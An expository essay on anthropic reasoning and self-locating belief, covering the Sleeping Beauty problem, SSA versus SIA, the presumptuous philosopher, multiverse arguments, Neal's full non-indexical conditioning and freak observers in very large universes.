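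Grace's argument supports the claim that the two sentences are different evidence, without assuming any particular probability. How much they differ depends on how likely you were to be on each planet, which SSA and SIA disagree about. Grace said she was not arguing for SIA in particular. A defender of the relevance-limiting thesis can also dispute her starting point. If "that creature exists, but it is not me" is not a further possibility once the world is fully described, then "I exist" does not rule out anything extra.

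### Elga's and Lewis's answers to Sleeping Beauty

Elga and Lewis give Beauty different credences, but both let purely indexical news change her opinion about the coin. Her three possible situations are H1 (Monday after heads), T1 (Monday after tails) and T2 (Tuesday after tails).

Elga compares the three situations in pairs. T1 and T2 belong to the same world and feel the same, so Beauty should think them equally likely. To compare H1 with T1, Elga supposes that she learns it is Monday, which leaves only those two. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2, the chance of heads on a toss that has not happened yet. H1 and T1 are therefore also equally likely. Since all three situations are equally likely and heads is true only in H1, her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. When she learns that it is Monday, it rises to (1/3)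 / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

Lewis starts from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. When she wakes, she learns only that today is Monday or Tuesday. Lewis holds that this is not evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and she gives 1/4 each to T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday). When she learns that it is Monday, she conditions in the ordinary way, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. Lewis therefore has to say that "today is Monday" is a special kind of evidence about the toss, which entitles her to a credence that differs from the chance of 1/2.

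Both answers violate the relevance-limiting thesis. On Elga's account, Beauty's credence in heads falls when she wakes and rises when she learns that it is Monday, while on Lewis's it changes only when she learns that it is Monday. Titelbaum points out that Lewis's position therefore has no obvious defence. Lewis never explains why "today is Monday or Tuesday" is irrelevant to heads, and his supporters cannot appeal to the thesis, because his own account violates it once Beauty learns the day.

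If each waking counts as an observer, SIA gives Elga's answer, because there are two wakings after tails and one after heads. SSA gives Lewis's answer if the reference class contains only the wakings in the experiment. Those wakings all feel the same to her, so n/N is 1 in both worlds and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Once she learns that it is Monday, n/N is 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3. If the reference class also includes 100 ordinary mornings from the rest of her life, n/N on waking is 1/101 after heads and 2/102 after tails. SSA then puts her credence in heads at about 0.336, close to Elga's 1/3.

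### Titelbaum's argument

Elga's comparison of T1 and T2 uses a principle of indifference, which Adlam rejects. Titelbaum argues against the thesis without such a principle, using what he later called the certainty-loss framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classifies updating rules by which beliefs an earlier self passes on to a later one. Under some rules, Wednesday's credence that it is raining today becomes Thursday's credence that it rained yesterday. Under Halpern's and Meacham's rules, the earlier self passes on only absolute beliefs. Under Titelbaum's rule, it passes on any belief, indexical or absolute, if both selves are certain that the belief's truth value has not changed.

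The framework combines two principles. Limited conditionalization allows an agent to condition on what it has learned since an earlier time only if it is still certain of everything it was certain of then. Under the proper expansion principle, an agent may safely leave sentences out of its reasoning if, at each time, it is certain that every omitted sentence has the same truth value as some sentence it has kept. For example, someone who is certain that Bruce Wayne is Batman can work out what Batman's discoveries show without considering any sentences about Bruce Wayne. Titelbaum treats "today" in the same way. To a person who knows the date, it is another name for 4 July on one day and for 5 July on the next.

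To apply these principles to Beauty, Titelbaum borrows Elga's supposition that the researchers tell her the day before she goes back to sleep. He then reasons as follows:

1. Between Monday morning and Monday night, "today is Monday" does not change its truth value and Beauty loses no certainty, so she conditions on it. If the coin landed heads, it must be Monday. Her credence in heads at night is therefore her morning credence in heads divided by her morning credence that it is Monday. The divisor is less than 1, so her credence in heads rises during the day.
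2. On Sunday night and on Monday night, Beauty knows what day it is. She can leave out the sentences about "today", and what remains tells her nothing new about the coin. Her credence in heads on Monday night therefore equals her credence on Sunday night.
3. It follows that her credence in heads on Monday morning is lower than it was on Sunday night.

The argument does not assume that T1 and T2 are equally likely, or even that the coin is fair. If it is sound, both the thesis and Lewis's answer are wrong, though it does not establish that the correct answer is 1/3.

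Double-halfers reject step 1. Bostrom objects that by Monday night Beauty has also learned "I have been told today that it is Monday", so she should not condition on "today is Monday" alone. Titelbaum replies that she was certain in the morning that this sentence was false and is certain at night that it is true, so by the expansion principle she can leave it out. He can derive that principle from his other constraints when the agent loses no certainties, but here Beauty loses one. For such cases, he relies mainly on the framework's success with uncontroversial examples, and he concedes that Halpern could reject the framework.

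Lewis would have to reject step 2, which seems harder to reject. At both times Beauty knows what day it is, and in between she learns nothing else that bears on the coin, yet on his account her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The drug raises a further worry, because Frank Arntzenius has shown that conditioning can fail for an agent who merely suspects she has forgotten something. Titelbaum answers that the threat of memory loss stops Beauty from becoming certain that it is Monday but does not take away any certainty she had on Sunday. He adds a version without the drug, in which the researchers respond to tails by waking Beauty once and, at the same time, waking a perfect copy of her in an identical room.

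### Coloured paper

Titelbaum gets the exact figure of 1/3 from a variant that he calls Technicolor Beauty. A friend of Beauty's on the research team rolls a fair die. If it lands odd, he leaves red paper in her room on Monday and blue on Tuesday; if it lands even, he does the reverse. Beauty knows this, wakes and sees red. She can now identify today as "the red-paper day", and she has learned an absolute fact, namely that she is awake on the red-paper day. On Sunday, that had probability 1 given tails, when she wakes on both days, and 1/2 given heads. Therefore

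P(heads | awake on the red-paper day) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Halpern's and Meacham's rules give the same answer. Beauty learns an absolute fact in this variant, so it does not itself contradict the thesis, and Titelbaum still has to show that the answer carries over to the original problem. He considers the moment after Beauty wakes but before she sees the paper. She knows that she will see either red or blue and that her credence in heads will be 1/3 in both cases, so it should already be 1/3. At that moment, she knows no more about the coin than she does in the original problem.

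Meacham's rule blocks this step, as it did in his own example with black and white rooms. But Titelbaum points out that ordinary details can distinguish the wakings as well as coloured paper can. If a fly buzzes into the room or an experimenter coughs, and Beauty is not certain that the same thing happens on her other waking, Halpern's method puts her credence in heads below 1/2. Real wakings always differ in such details, so on this method hardly anyone in Beauty's position would have a credence of exactly 1/2. This seems a stronger reason to doubt the double-halfer answer than the three-step argument, which depends more heavily on the expansion principle.

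### The reference-class problem

Beauty's 100 ordinary mornings show how much SSA depends on who or what belongs to the reference class. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether it should include only humans or also pangolins, ants, ant colonies and supercomputers. In the robot example, suppose world C also contains two human technicians and D contains none. If only robots count, SSA still gives D a credence of 1/2. If the technicians count too, robots that see red make up one third of the observers in C and all of them in D, so the credence in D rises to 3/4. SIA gives 3/4 either way, because it counts only observers the robot could be, and the robot knows that it is not a technician.

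In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book on anthropic reasoning, Bostrom replies that the right reference class can depend on context. He applies SSA to observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life, and allows different moments to use different reference classes.

In his main example, an incubator tosses a fair coin. After heads, it creates a man with a black beard and a man with a white beard, in separate rooms. After tails, it creates only the man with the black beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on. Suppose each man's hour counts as one observer-moment, and all observer-moments belong to one reference class. The moments at which someone knows that he has a black beard then make up 1/4 of the total after heads and 1/2 after tails, so a man who sees his black beard should have a credence of 1/3 in heads. This reasoning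 is a small version of the Doomsday Argument, because it favours the world with fewer people.

Bostrom's alternative is to put the moments of knowing that one has a black beard in a separate class. That class then contains only such moments whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the credence in heads is 1/2. In the dark, the man would have given heads a credence of 1/3 conditional on his beard being black. Bostrom says the man need not keep that conditional credence once the light is on, because he is now at a different moment and no longer has the indexical information that he is in the dark hour.

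If the class shrinks until it contains only moments that feel exactly like one's own, n/N is 1 in every world that has any such moment. SSA then assigns each world the same credence that Meacham's rule does. Bostrom rejects a class this small. In another of his examples, one theory implies two black-bearded observers and one white-bearded observer, and a rival theory implies the reverse. He thinks an observer with a black beard should favour the theory that implies more black-bearded observers, just as a robot that sees red should favour B. The class must therefore include some observers whose evidence differs from one's own.

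Bostrom does not say exactly where the boundary lies, and he accepts that rational people may draw it differently. Two robots with the same priors and the same evidence could then disagree about the world and both be rational. Others keep a broad class and accept the consequences. Bradley, in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, defends both the Doomsday Argument and the answer of 1/2 for waking Beauty. He thinks such cases are troublesome because of selection effects, not because the evidence is self-locating. Selection effects arise when the way evidence reaches an observer affects what the observer could have found.

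### The presumptuous philosopher

Isaacs and colleagues give a version of the Doomsday Argument with a known chance of disaster. A device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in 2200. Otherwise, humanity will last a billion years and spread through the universe. You know who you are and what year it is, so each possible history contains exactly one observer who could be you. SSA divides this number by the total number of observers, which is billions of times larger if humanity survives. Even if the total were only one billion times larger, the odds of disaster would go from one in a million to about a thousand to one in favour. Under SIA, the probability of disaster remains one in a million, because exactly one observer could be you whether or not humanity survives.

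SIA has a comparable problem, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that they consider equally plausible. The first implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. If they run it anyway and the result favours the first theory by a million to one, SIA still favours the second by a million to one.

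Isaacs and colleagues find this kind of result counterintuitive but not senseless, and they do not think discomfort with it is enough to reject it. If there are more people, it is fairly natural to think that you were more likely to be one of them. Supporters of SSA with a broad reference class are also in a weak position to object, since they can become almost certain of a disaster without examining the device that would cause it.

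Titelbaum's method may lead to the same conclusion as SIA. Isaacs and colleagues apply his coloured-paper technique to worlds of different sizes, and it also works for C and D. Suppose the robots in D have plates numbered one to three, and the only robot in C has one of these numbers, chosen at random. A robot sees red and reads "two" on its plate. The probability that some robot has that number and sees red is 1/3 in C and 1 in D, so the robot's credence in D is 3/4. If the plates make no difference to what the robot should think about C and D, its credence in D should also be 3/4 without them.

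Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that Titelbaum might not welcome this use of his method, which he designed for agents whose certainties change over time. On Sunday, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads, and she then wakes up, but the philosopher could not have weighed the two theories before he existed. So one can accept 1/3 for Beauty and still deny that one's own existence favours larger worlds.

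### One universe or many

The same rules bear on a question in cosmology. According to many physicists, a universe with laws like ours was very unlikely to support life, and people often take this apparent fine-tuning as evidence of many universes. Ian Hacking and Roger White object that our evidence is that *this* universe has life, and that other universes would not have made that more likely. In Hacking's analogy, a gambler who rolls a double six should not conclude that there have been many rolls that night.

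Isaacs and colleagues test the objection on a small model in which each universe is a room. The model has one room with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3. Each room is equally likely to be any of four colours, and you find yourself in a black one. The table shows how much this raises the odds that there are four rooms, first if every room is occupied and then if each has a one-in-ten chance of being occupied.

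| Rule | Every room occupied | One-in-ten chance of an occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Meacham | about 2.7 | about 3.8 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| SSA | 1 | about 3.4 |

When life is unlikely, all three rules favour many universes. White is right that fine-tuning adds nothing under SIA, since the factor is 4 in both columns. Isaacs and colleagues also prove a more general result for universes whose contents are independent and follow the same probabilities however many universes there are. Let p be the chance that a given universe has life. Given some further assumptions, chiefly that exactly similar universes give their inhabitants the same evidence, finding yourself alive favours n universes over one for any n between 1 and 1/p. Anyone who defends Hacking and White's conclusion would have to reject one of the proof's assumptions.

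Under SSA and SIA, the colour of your room makes no difference to the result in this model. Under Meacham's rule it does, because at least one room is more likely to be both occupied and black if there are more rooms, and the effect grows as the evidence becomes more specific. Isaacs and colleagues imagine someone who starts with a one-in-a-million credence that there are 10^100 universes rather than one, and who then reads a 410-page book of random letters. The probability that somebody reads exactly this book is almost 10^100 times higher if there are 10^100 universes, so under Meacham's rule the reader's credence in them rises to 0.999…, with 94 nines. SIA favours the larger number just as strongly, whatever the reader has seen. Only under SSA does the book not count in favour of more universes.

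## The view that indexical evidence should be restated as an absolute sentence

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, built a method of reasoning on the effect that makes the book of random letters favour many universes under Meacham's rule. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes that an agent drop the word "I" from its evidence and condition on the absolute sentence that someone exists with all of its present memories and experiences. If m stands for those memories and experiences, the new credence in a world w is

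P_new(w) = P(w) × P(someone has m | w) / K,

where K again makes the credences sum to 1. Neal calls this full non-indexical conditioning (FNC).

He includes every memory because conditioning on an irrelevant fact leaves the answer unchanged, and in puzzles about observers it is hard to tell which facts are irrelevant. He leaves out "I" to avoid reference classes. In his view, the choice of a reference class has no connection to factual beliefs and at most expresses an ethical judgement, so it should not affect what anyone believes about the world.

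For absolute hypotheses, Neal's formula gives the same result as Meacham's rule if both start from the same priors and total experience. Meacham and Halpern treat Beauty's wakings as exactly alike and get 1/2. Neal thinks real experiences are never exactly alike, so he gets a different answer.

Neal uses an example to show why the agent must restate all of its evidence. In it, you are a subject in a study with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely beforehand. Every subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on "some subject got heads, tails, tails", your credence that there are 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. Neal objects that you had to get some sequence, so the particular one should not matter, and that your being recruited should favour a large study more strongly than this. Your full evidence also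 includes your age, your hair colour and everything else you know about yourself. If each subject has a tiny probability ε of fitting that description, the probability that one of n subjects fits it and tosses your sequence is very nearly n × ε/8. The ε/8 cancels, so your credence in n subjects is n/210, which is 0.095 for n = 20. Conditioning on "I was recruited and I got heads, tails, tails" gives the same answer.

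### Robots with random memories

The robot examples show how much detail is enough. Give each robot a memory of k random bits, independent of the lights and of the other robots' memories, so that any particular string has probability p = 1/2^k. A robot sees red and finds the string m in its memory. It then conditions on "some robot sees red and has m in its memory". If n robots see red, the probability that none of them has m is (1 − p)^n, so the sentence has probability

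1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is p in A and C, 2p − p² in B, and 3p − 3p² + p³ in D. Since the two worlds in each example start out equally likely,

P(B) = (2 − p) / (3 − p) and P(D) = (3 − 3p + p²) / (4 − 3p + p²).

| Bits of memory | Credence in B | Credence in D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

A robot with no memory gets the answers that Meacham's rule gave earlier. A robot with ten bits of memory almost exactly matches SIA, which gives 2/3 and 3/4. If no two robots could share a memory, n robots would have n separate chances to match m, and the probability of a match would be exactly np. The terms in p² and p³ correct for cases in which two or more robots have the same string. When duplicates are rare, these terms hardly change the probability, and p cancels when the robot compares worlds, leaving the factor n that SIA uses.

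Duplicates of a human being are very rare. Neal calculates that even if each of a person's 100 billion neurons stored only one useful bit, there would be about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. He estimates that the observable universe contains at most about 10^42 observers, assuming that every star has a populated planet. He therefore applies the method at first only to universes small enough that nobody is likely to have a duplicate.

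### Beauty, the Prince and the sailor's child

Like Titelbaum, Neal relies on the small details that distinguish one waking from another, such as which way a fly crawls on the wall. Beauty has two chances to have exactly her current experiences if the coin lands tails, but only one if it lands heads. The sentence "Beauty at some time has these experiences" is therefore almost twice as probable given tails as given heads, so her credence in heads should be very close to 1/3.

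Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, gives the exact formula. Let p be the probability that a given waking contains Beauty's present stream of experience, and let q be the probability that Tuesday's waking contains it too if Monday's does. The absolute sentence has probability p after heads and 2p − pq after tails, so

P(heads | Beauty at some time has these experiences) = 1 / (3 − q).

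If the experimenters put a white marble by her bed on one day and a black one on the other, in random order, she can't have the same experience on both days, so q is 0 and the answer is exactly 1/3. If they could make the two days identical, q would be 1 and the answer would be 1/2. Van Horn accepts that any value in between is possible, depending on details that the usual story leaves out.

Neal supports 1/3 with a second argument that does not depend on flies. He imagines companion observers, who share all of an agent's information but have a different role in the problem. Two rational people who have pooled their information should agree about the facts, so he rejects any rule that makes companions disagree. Beauty's companion is the Prince, whom the researchers wake in her room on both days, however the coin lands, after making him forget any earlier waking. Neal says that when the Prince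 finds Beauty awake, he should clearly give heads a credence of 1/3, because she is awake for one of his two wakings after heads and for both after tails. Beauty knows everything he knows, so she should agree. She could work out his answer even if he stayed behind a curtain, and Neal asks whether it would matter if the Prince were not there at all.

Neal intends the device to show that Beauty cannot defend 1/2 by appealing to SSA. If she takes her own wakings as the reference class and the Prince takes his, she says 1/2 and he says 1/3. If both use a class that contains both sets of wakings, they agree on 2/5, a figure nobody had proposed. If the class contains all human wakings, they agree on about 1/3. Under FNC, companions who have shared everything they know condition on the same absolute sentence, so they cannot disagree.

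Neal admits that several incompatible rules might each pass this test. Meacham's rule passes it if the two days do not differ in detail. Finding Beauty awake then rules out no world, because she is awake on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the Prince stays at 1/2 and agrees with her. But he must then treat finding her asleep as proof of heads, even though finding her awake is no evidence for tails.

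Neal also tells a version without amnesia. A sailor visits two ports, in each of which a woman wants to have his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city is listed first in a guidebook he has not yet read. You are his child, and you know all this but have never seen the guidebook. Your mother was certain to have his child after tails and had a 1/2 chance of it after heads, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. Your mother is the companion here and would reason the same way. If you then look in the guidebook and find your city listed first, the probability rises to 1/2, just as Beauty's credence in heads does when she learns that it is Monday.

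A double-halfer can accept 1/3 for the sailor's child, because "the woman in this port had his child" is an absolute fact that might have been false. The disagreement is over whether Beauty is in the same position. According to a reply to Neal in the discussion of Van Horn's essay, the sailor's story matches a modified experiment in which Beauty's two wakings cannot be alike and a second coin decides which day she wakes after heads. That experiment is very similar to Titelbaum's case with coloured paper.

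### Existence as ordinary evidence

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong argues that when you have no exact duplicates, reasoning from your own existence is ordinary Bayesian updating. If a theory has prior probability P and gives you probability Q of existing, your new credence in it should be proportional to P × Q. An outsider who learned that you exist would make the same update.

Armstrong begins by imagining that you are walking through woods where one of two roads may have a booby trap. You take road A and survive, so you conclude that any trap must have been on road B. You would reason the same way if the possible trap were instead a roadblock or a stretch of road painted bright pink. Armstrong thinks it makes no difference that the trap would have killed you, even though you can't reason once you are dead. Suppose the trap would have given you a moment's warning. At that moment you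 would have been alive in either case, and you would have updated normally on whether you saw a trap. He thinks your credences now should agree with the ones you had then.

Armstrong extends this argument into the past. People who were alive during the Cuban missile crisis would have known the next day whether nuclear war had begun, and you should agree with them if you share their priors and evidence. For the time before life, he substitutes an imaginary machine that records what happens on Earth. Both play the part of Neal's companions, but the step using the machine is weaker than the others because such a recorder probably never existed. Armstrong considers the crucial assumption to be that the manner of a death that never happened cannot affect what you should believe now.

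On this account, SIA need not favour large populations. If life exists either on all of a trillion planets or on a single one chosen at random, finding life on your own planet favours "all" by a trillion to one. If instead each planet independently has life with probability 1/2, finding life on yours raises the expected number of planets with life by only half a planet. Armstrong concludes that the presumptuous philosopher gets his extreme result from his choice of priors.

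Neal defends the preference for populous theories only when the rivals agree about the size of the universe and differ over how densely observers fill it. One of his examples is a 1983 theory that planets like Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. If that region is a tenth of the galaxy, and the theory starts out as probable as a rival that allows such planets everywhere, its probability falls to 1/11. When the theories differ over the size of the universe itself, he thinks the thought experiment supports no clear conclusion.

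### The dispute over self-locating evidence

Bloggers have recently argued over whether anyone needs self-locating evidence. In *You Need Self-Locating Evidence!*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses an example from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Beauty wakes on two successive days and forgets the first. On each day she sees the result of a fresh coin toss. Today she sees heads. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the probability that the two coins landed the same way is obviously 1/2, since today's result is no evidence about the other coin. He argues that someone who rejects self-locating evidence can only rule out two tails. That leaves three equally likely results, and the coins match in only one, so the answer would be 1/3. Beauty would also give 1/3 if she saw tails, so she could predict before looking that her probability would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

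In reply, apeinthecoat102771, in *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, defends 1/3. He compares the case to a puzzle about a family with two children, in which learning that at least one is a boy makes the probability of two boys 1/3. In his short simulation, Beauty bets on both coins being heads. If she bets once in each run in which she sees heads, she breaks even at odds of two to one. If she bets every time she sees heads, she breaks even at one to one, which he attributes to her winning twice when both coins land heads. In his view, probability measures uncertainty between runs of an experiment and never within a run. "Today is Monday" therefore has a probability if Beauty wakes only once in each run, but not if she may wake twice. A reader objected that a bookmaker could offer her a bet on its being Monday, which would have a definite winner.

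Both bloggers assume that, without self-locating evidence, Beauty learns only "at least one coin landed heads". Neal would say this leaves out most of her evidence, just as "some subject got heads, tails, tails" did. Suppose she also notices details that have a small probability p of occurring on any given day. "On some day Beauty sees heads and these details" has probability 2p − p² if both coins land heads and p if only one does. Her credence that the coins match is then (2 − p) / (4 − p), which is 1/3 when there are no distinguishing details (p = 1) and approaches 1/2 as p shrinks. An absolute sentence can therefore yield the answer Bentham's Bulldog wanted rather than the one apeinthecoat102771 defends.

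### Small memories and drifting credences

It seems strange that a robot's opinion about the world should depend on how many random bits it can store. Neal can reply that the bits matter only because they make duplicates unlikely, and that any person has far more than enough. He thinks it is arguably impossible for Beauty's experiences to repeat exactly, and warns that fantastic assumptions often undermine the premises people then use.

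His companion test nevertheless causes trouble for FNC when the agents are simple. Suppose each robot in A and B has no memory, but has a companion that sees the same light and has ten random bits. The companion's credence in B will be 0.667 whatever its bits are, and the robot can work this out without asking. Beauty was supposed to adopt the Prince's answer for this same reason, but under FNC the robot should stay at 1/2 until it learns the bits.

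The same thing can happen to a single agent over time. Van Horn imagines that Beauty is an AI whose only experience after waking is a series of random bits. Her credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes, 2/5 after one bit and 4/11 after two, and it keeps falling towards 1/3. A reader asked why she should wait for the first bit before lowering her credence, if she knows that either value will lower it. Van Horn replied that an agent's present credence must equal the average of its possible later credences only if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. "Beauty at some time sees 0" and "Beauty at some time sees 1" can both be true after tails, and their probabilities, 5/8 each, add up to more than 1.

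That answer shows that FNC does not violate the laws of probability. But Beauty is about to see exactly one bit, and she knows what her credence will be after she sees it. Van Horn can disregard this only because he does not count "I am about to see 0" as a proposition.

Armstrong's *Anthropics* (2019) describes a larger shift. Suppose there is either one copy of you or 99, with equal probability, and every copy will see a long series of random bits. Your credence that there are 99 copies starts at 1/2 and rises to about 0.99, whichever bits you see. If the copies then forget everything except the last bit, that credence falls to about 2/3. A person would pass through the early part of the rise within moments of waking, because human experience is so detailed, but a simple program might stay in it for a long time.

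Other rules have similar problems. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018), Armstrong considers a coin toss after which someone duplicates you, immediately if it lands tails and a minute later if heads. Under SIA, your credence in tails is 2/3 during that minute and 1/2 afterwards. One reader defended SIA by arguing that you lose information when you can no longer be sure that you are the original. That defence does not work for FNC, because an agent that watches random bits arrive loses no information. *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* finds that SIA makes Beauty's credence shift predictably between Sunday and Monday, whereas SSA usually avoids this but violates Bayes' rule elsewhere.

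### Choosing the sentence

FNC does not assign a credence to "today is Monday" or "I am robot number two". Van Horn's nearest substitute is the absolute sentence "at some time on Monday, Beauty has memories m". If only one waking contains m, Beauty can use this sentence in place of "today is Monday". If both do, the Monday and Tuesday versions of the sentence are both true, and she can't use them to work out what day it is. A reader pointed out that she might still care which day it is, for example if the experimenters hand out a biscuit on Monday and ice cream on Tuesday. Adlam calls such cases purely self-locating, and FNC gives no guidance about them.

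Even without duplicates, the agent needs a first-person fact to apply the method. In world B, the absolute sentences "some robot with memory 0110 sees red" and "some robot with memory 1011 sees red" might both be true. A robot conditions on the first because it finds 0110 in its own memory.

How someone should update on such a sentence depends on how they learned it. Suppose an outsider decides in advance to ask whether any robot in the light has the memory 0110, and the answer is yes. Their credence in B should then match the one FNC gives. But if the outsider asks for the memory of any one robot in the light and hears "0110", their credence in B should stay at 1/2, because that reply was equally likely in A and B. A critic of Van Horn's essay made the same point about a family with two children. If all you know is that at least one was born on a Tuesday, the probability that both were born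 on the same day of the week is 1/13. If you pick one child at random and learn that it was born on a Tuesday, the probability is 1/7. The critic thought Beauty's evidence was of the second kind.

Van Horn answered that this would be right if an unpredictable process had picked a single day for Beauty to wake, but that is not what happens in the story. Adlam would agree that nothing selected Beauty's present waking from among the others. But Beauty also did not decide in advance to look for these particular experiences, so her position is no closer to the first outsider's than to the second's.

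## Whether evidence keeps its force in a very large universe

FNC works only if "someone has all of my memories and experiences" is more probable on some theories than on others. In a large enough universe, that sentence is almost certain on every theory. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, explains why using black holes, which evaporate by emitting random radiation. A black hole has a minute probability of emitting any given object, including a human brain in any given state. Colliding molecules in a gas cloud could also assemble such a brain by chance. Philosophers call observers that form in these ways freak observers. If there are infinitely many black holes, the probability is 1 that every experience a human being could have occurs in some brain.

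If two theories both imply a universe so large that every possible result of every experiment is observed somewhere, then "someone observes X" can't favour either theory. This applies to any experiment, not just to astronomical observations.

### The temperature of the background radiation

Bostrom's main example is the cosmic background radiation, a faint microwave glow that fills the sky. Astronomers measure its temperature as about 2.7 kelvin (K). Suppose one theory says the temperature is 2.7 K and a rival says it is 3.1 K, but both imply a universe so large that some observers measure 2.7 K and others 3.1 K.

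Suppose that the two theories start out equally likely and that 10^30 observers measure the temperature whichever theory is true. One measurement in a billion is wrong, and on the 3.1 K theory every wrong reading is 2.7 K. About 10^30 observers then read 2.7 K if the 2.7 K theory is true, and about 10^21 do if the 3.1 K theory is true. Either way, it is practically certain that someone reads 2.7 K, so an agent who conditions on "someone reads 2.7 K" keeps a credence of 1/2 in each theory.

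Counting only accurate observations doesn't help. Bostrom points out that chance can produce a working instrument and suitable surroundings along with a brain. Even if the temperature is 3.1 K almost everywhere, someone may correctly measure 2.7 K in a region where a fluctuation has lowered it.

His solution is to condition on "we read 2.7 K". Under SSA, the probability of this is almost 1 on the first theory and one in a billion on the second, so the evidence favours the first by about a billion to one. SIA gives the same odds, because the total number of observers is the same on both theories. Here too, the reference class for SSA has to include people with other readings, or the evidence would not favour either theory.

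### How FNC copes, and where it stops

Neal thinks misleading observations are more likely to come from faulty equipment, incompetence or fraud than from black holes. He puts the chance that a given scientific observation is wrong at one in a billion at least. The observable universe probably has more than a billion inhabited planets, so many observers have probably been misled. FNC can still use the evidence because the agent conditions on "someone with all my other memories reads 2.7 K", which is much less likely to be true by accident than "someone reads 2.7 K".

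Suppose that, on either theory, an average of λ observers measure the temperature and share all my other memories. If they arise independently, the probability that at least one of them reads 2.7 K is about 1 − e^(−λ) on the first theory and 1 − e^(−λ/1,000,000,000) on the second.

| Average number with my other memories (λ) | Probability on the 2.7 K theory | Probability on the 3.1 K theory | Odds for 2.7 K |
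|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10^−6 | 10^−15 | a billion to 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 10^−9 | 630 million to 1 |
| A billion | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |

A few duplicates therefore weaken the evidence only slightly. It loses its force only when there are so many duplicates that at least one has probably been misled. Neal estimates that the universe would need to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe before we could expect even one duplicate.

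Even when evidence counts under both FNC and SSA, its strength can differ. In another of Neal's examples, one theory implies universes with 10^500 sets of physical laws, of which 10^10 allow intelligent life and 10^6 fit your memories. A rival theory implies the same number of universes, all with one set of laws, which fits your memories. If the theories start out equally likely, the odds for the theory with many sets of laws are 10^−4 under SSA, because only inhabited universes count. Under FNC they are 10^−494, because so few of all that theory's universes could contain someone with your memories.

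Many cosmologists believe that the early universe expanded very rapidly, in a process called inflation. Neal says that most inflation theories imply an infinite universe, in which someone with your memories is certain to exist whatever else is true. He accepts that FNC can't deal with freak observers in such a universe. For now, he recommends ignoring infinity, as everyone does in everyday life. He doubts that the difference between an extremely large universe and an infinite one could matter to what we believe about our own region, especially since the distant parts have never affected us.

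This advice fits badly with his own rule. Neal acknowledges that FNC very strongly favours an infinite universe over one only a few billion light years across, because someone with your memories is far more likely to exist in the infinite one. An agent who gives the infinite universe any appreciable prior credence will therefore become almost certain that it lives in a universe where FNC cannot use the temperature reading. Neal's best defence is probably that nobody has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to universes of different sizes.

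Meacham's rule gives the same figures as the table, so it fails at the same point. Being confident of not being a freak observer does not help a defender of the relevance-limiting thesis, because under Meacham's rule that confidence does not affect credence in either theory. Lacki's framework seems to offer a way out, because at any particular location the agent might occupy, a reading of 2.7 K is a billion times more likely if the first theory is true. To use the framework, the agent must match locations in one theory's universe with locations in the other's, which is easy for numbered robots but may not be for universes with different histories.

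### Testing a theory together with a location

The physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle make the assumption about location explicit, so that scientists can test it. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, begin with third-person probabilities, which concern what the universe contains. A physical theory supplies these. To test the theory, we need first-person probabilities, which concern what we will observe. If the universe contains N copies of all our data, the theory does not specify which copy is us. We have to add a probability ξ_A that we are the copy at location A, for each of the N locations. Srednicki and Hartle call this set of probabilities a xerographic distribution. The probability that we will observe q next is then

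P(we observe q) = sum of ξ_A × P(the copy at A observes q) over every location A.

On this view, scientists test a framework, which is a theory T together with a distribution ξ. They give each framework a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule.

The paper illustrates the method with a universe that goes through N cycles. Each cycle is entirely red or entirely blue and has some chance of containing an observer. We see red. One theory implies that every cycle is red, and another implies that only some are. Suppose N is 10,000, each cycle has a one-in-ten chance of containing an observer, and 100 cycles are red on the second theory. The table gives the probability of our data in each framework.

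| Assumption about who we are | Every cycle red | 100 cycles red |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any observer | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Equally likely to be any observer who sees red | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seeing red favours the theory that every cycle is red by 100 to one if we could be any observer, but it favours neither theory if we could only be an observer who sees red. Someone who starts with equal credence in the four frameworks ends up with about 0.66 credence in the theory that every cycle is red. Three of the four frameworks fit the data almost perfectly, so a person's choice among them depends on their priors.

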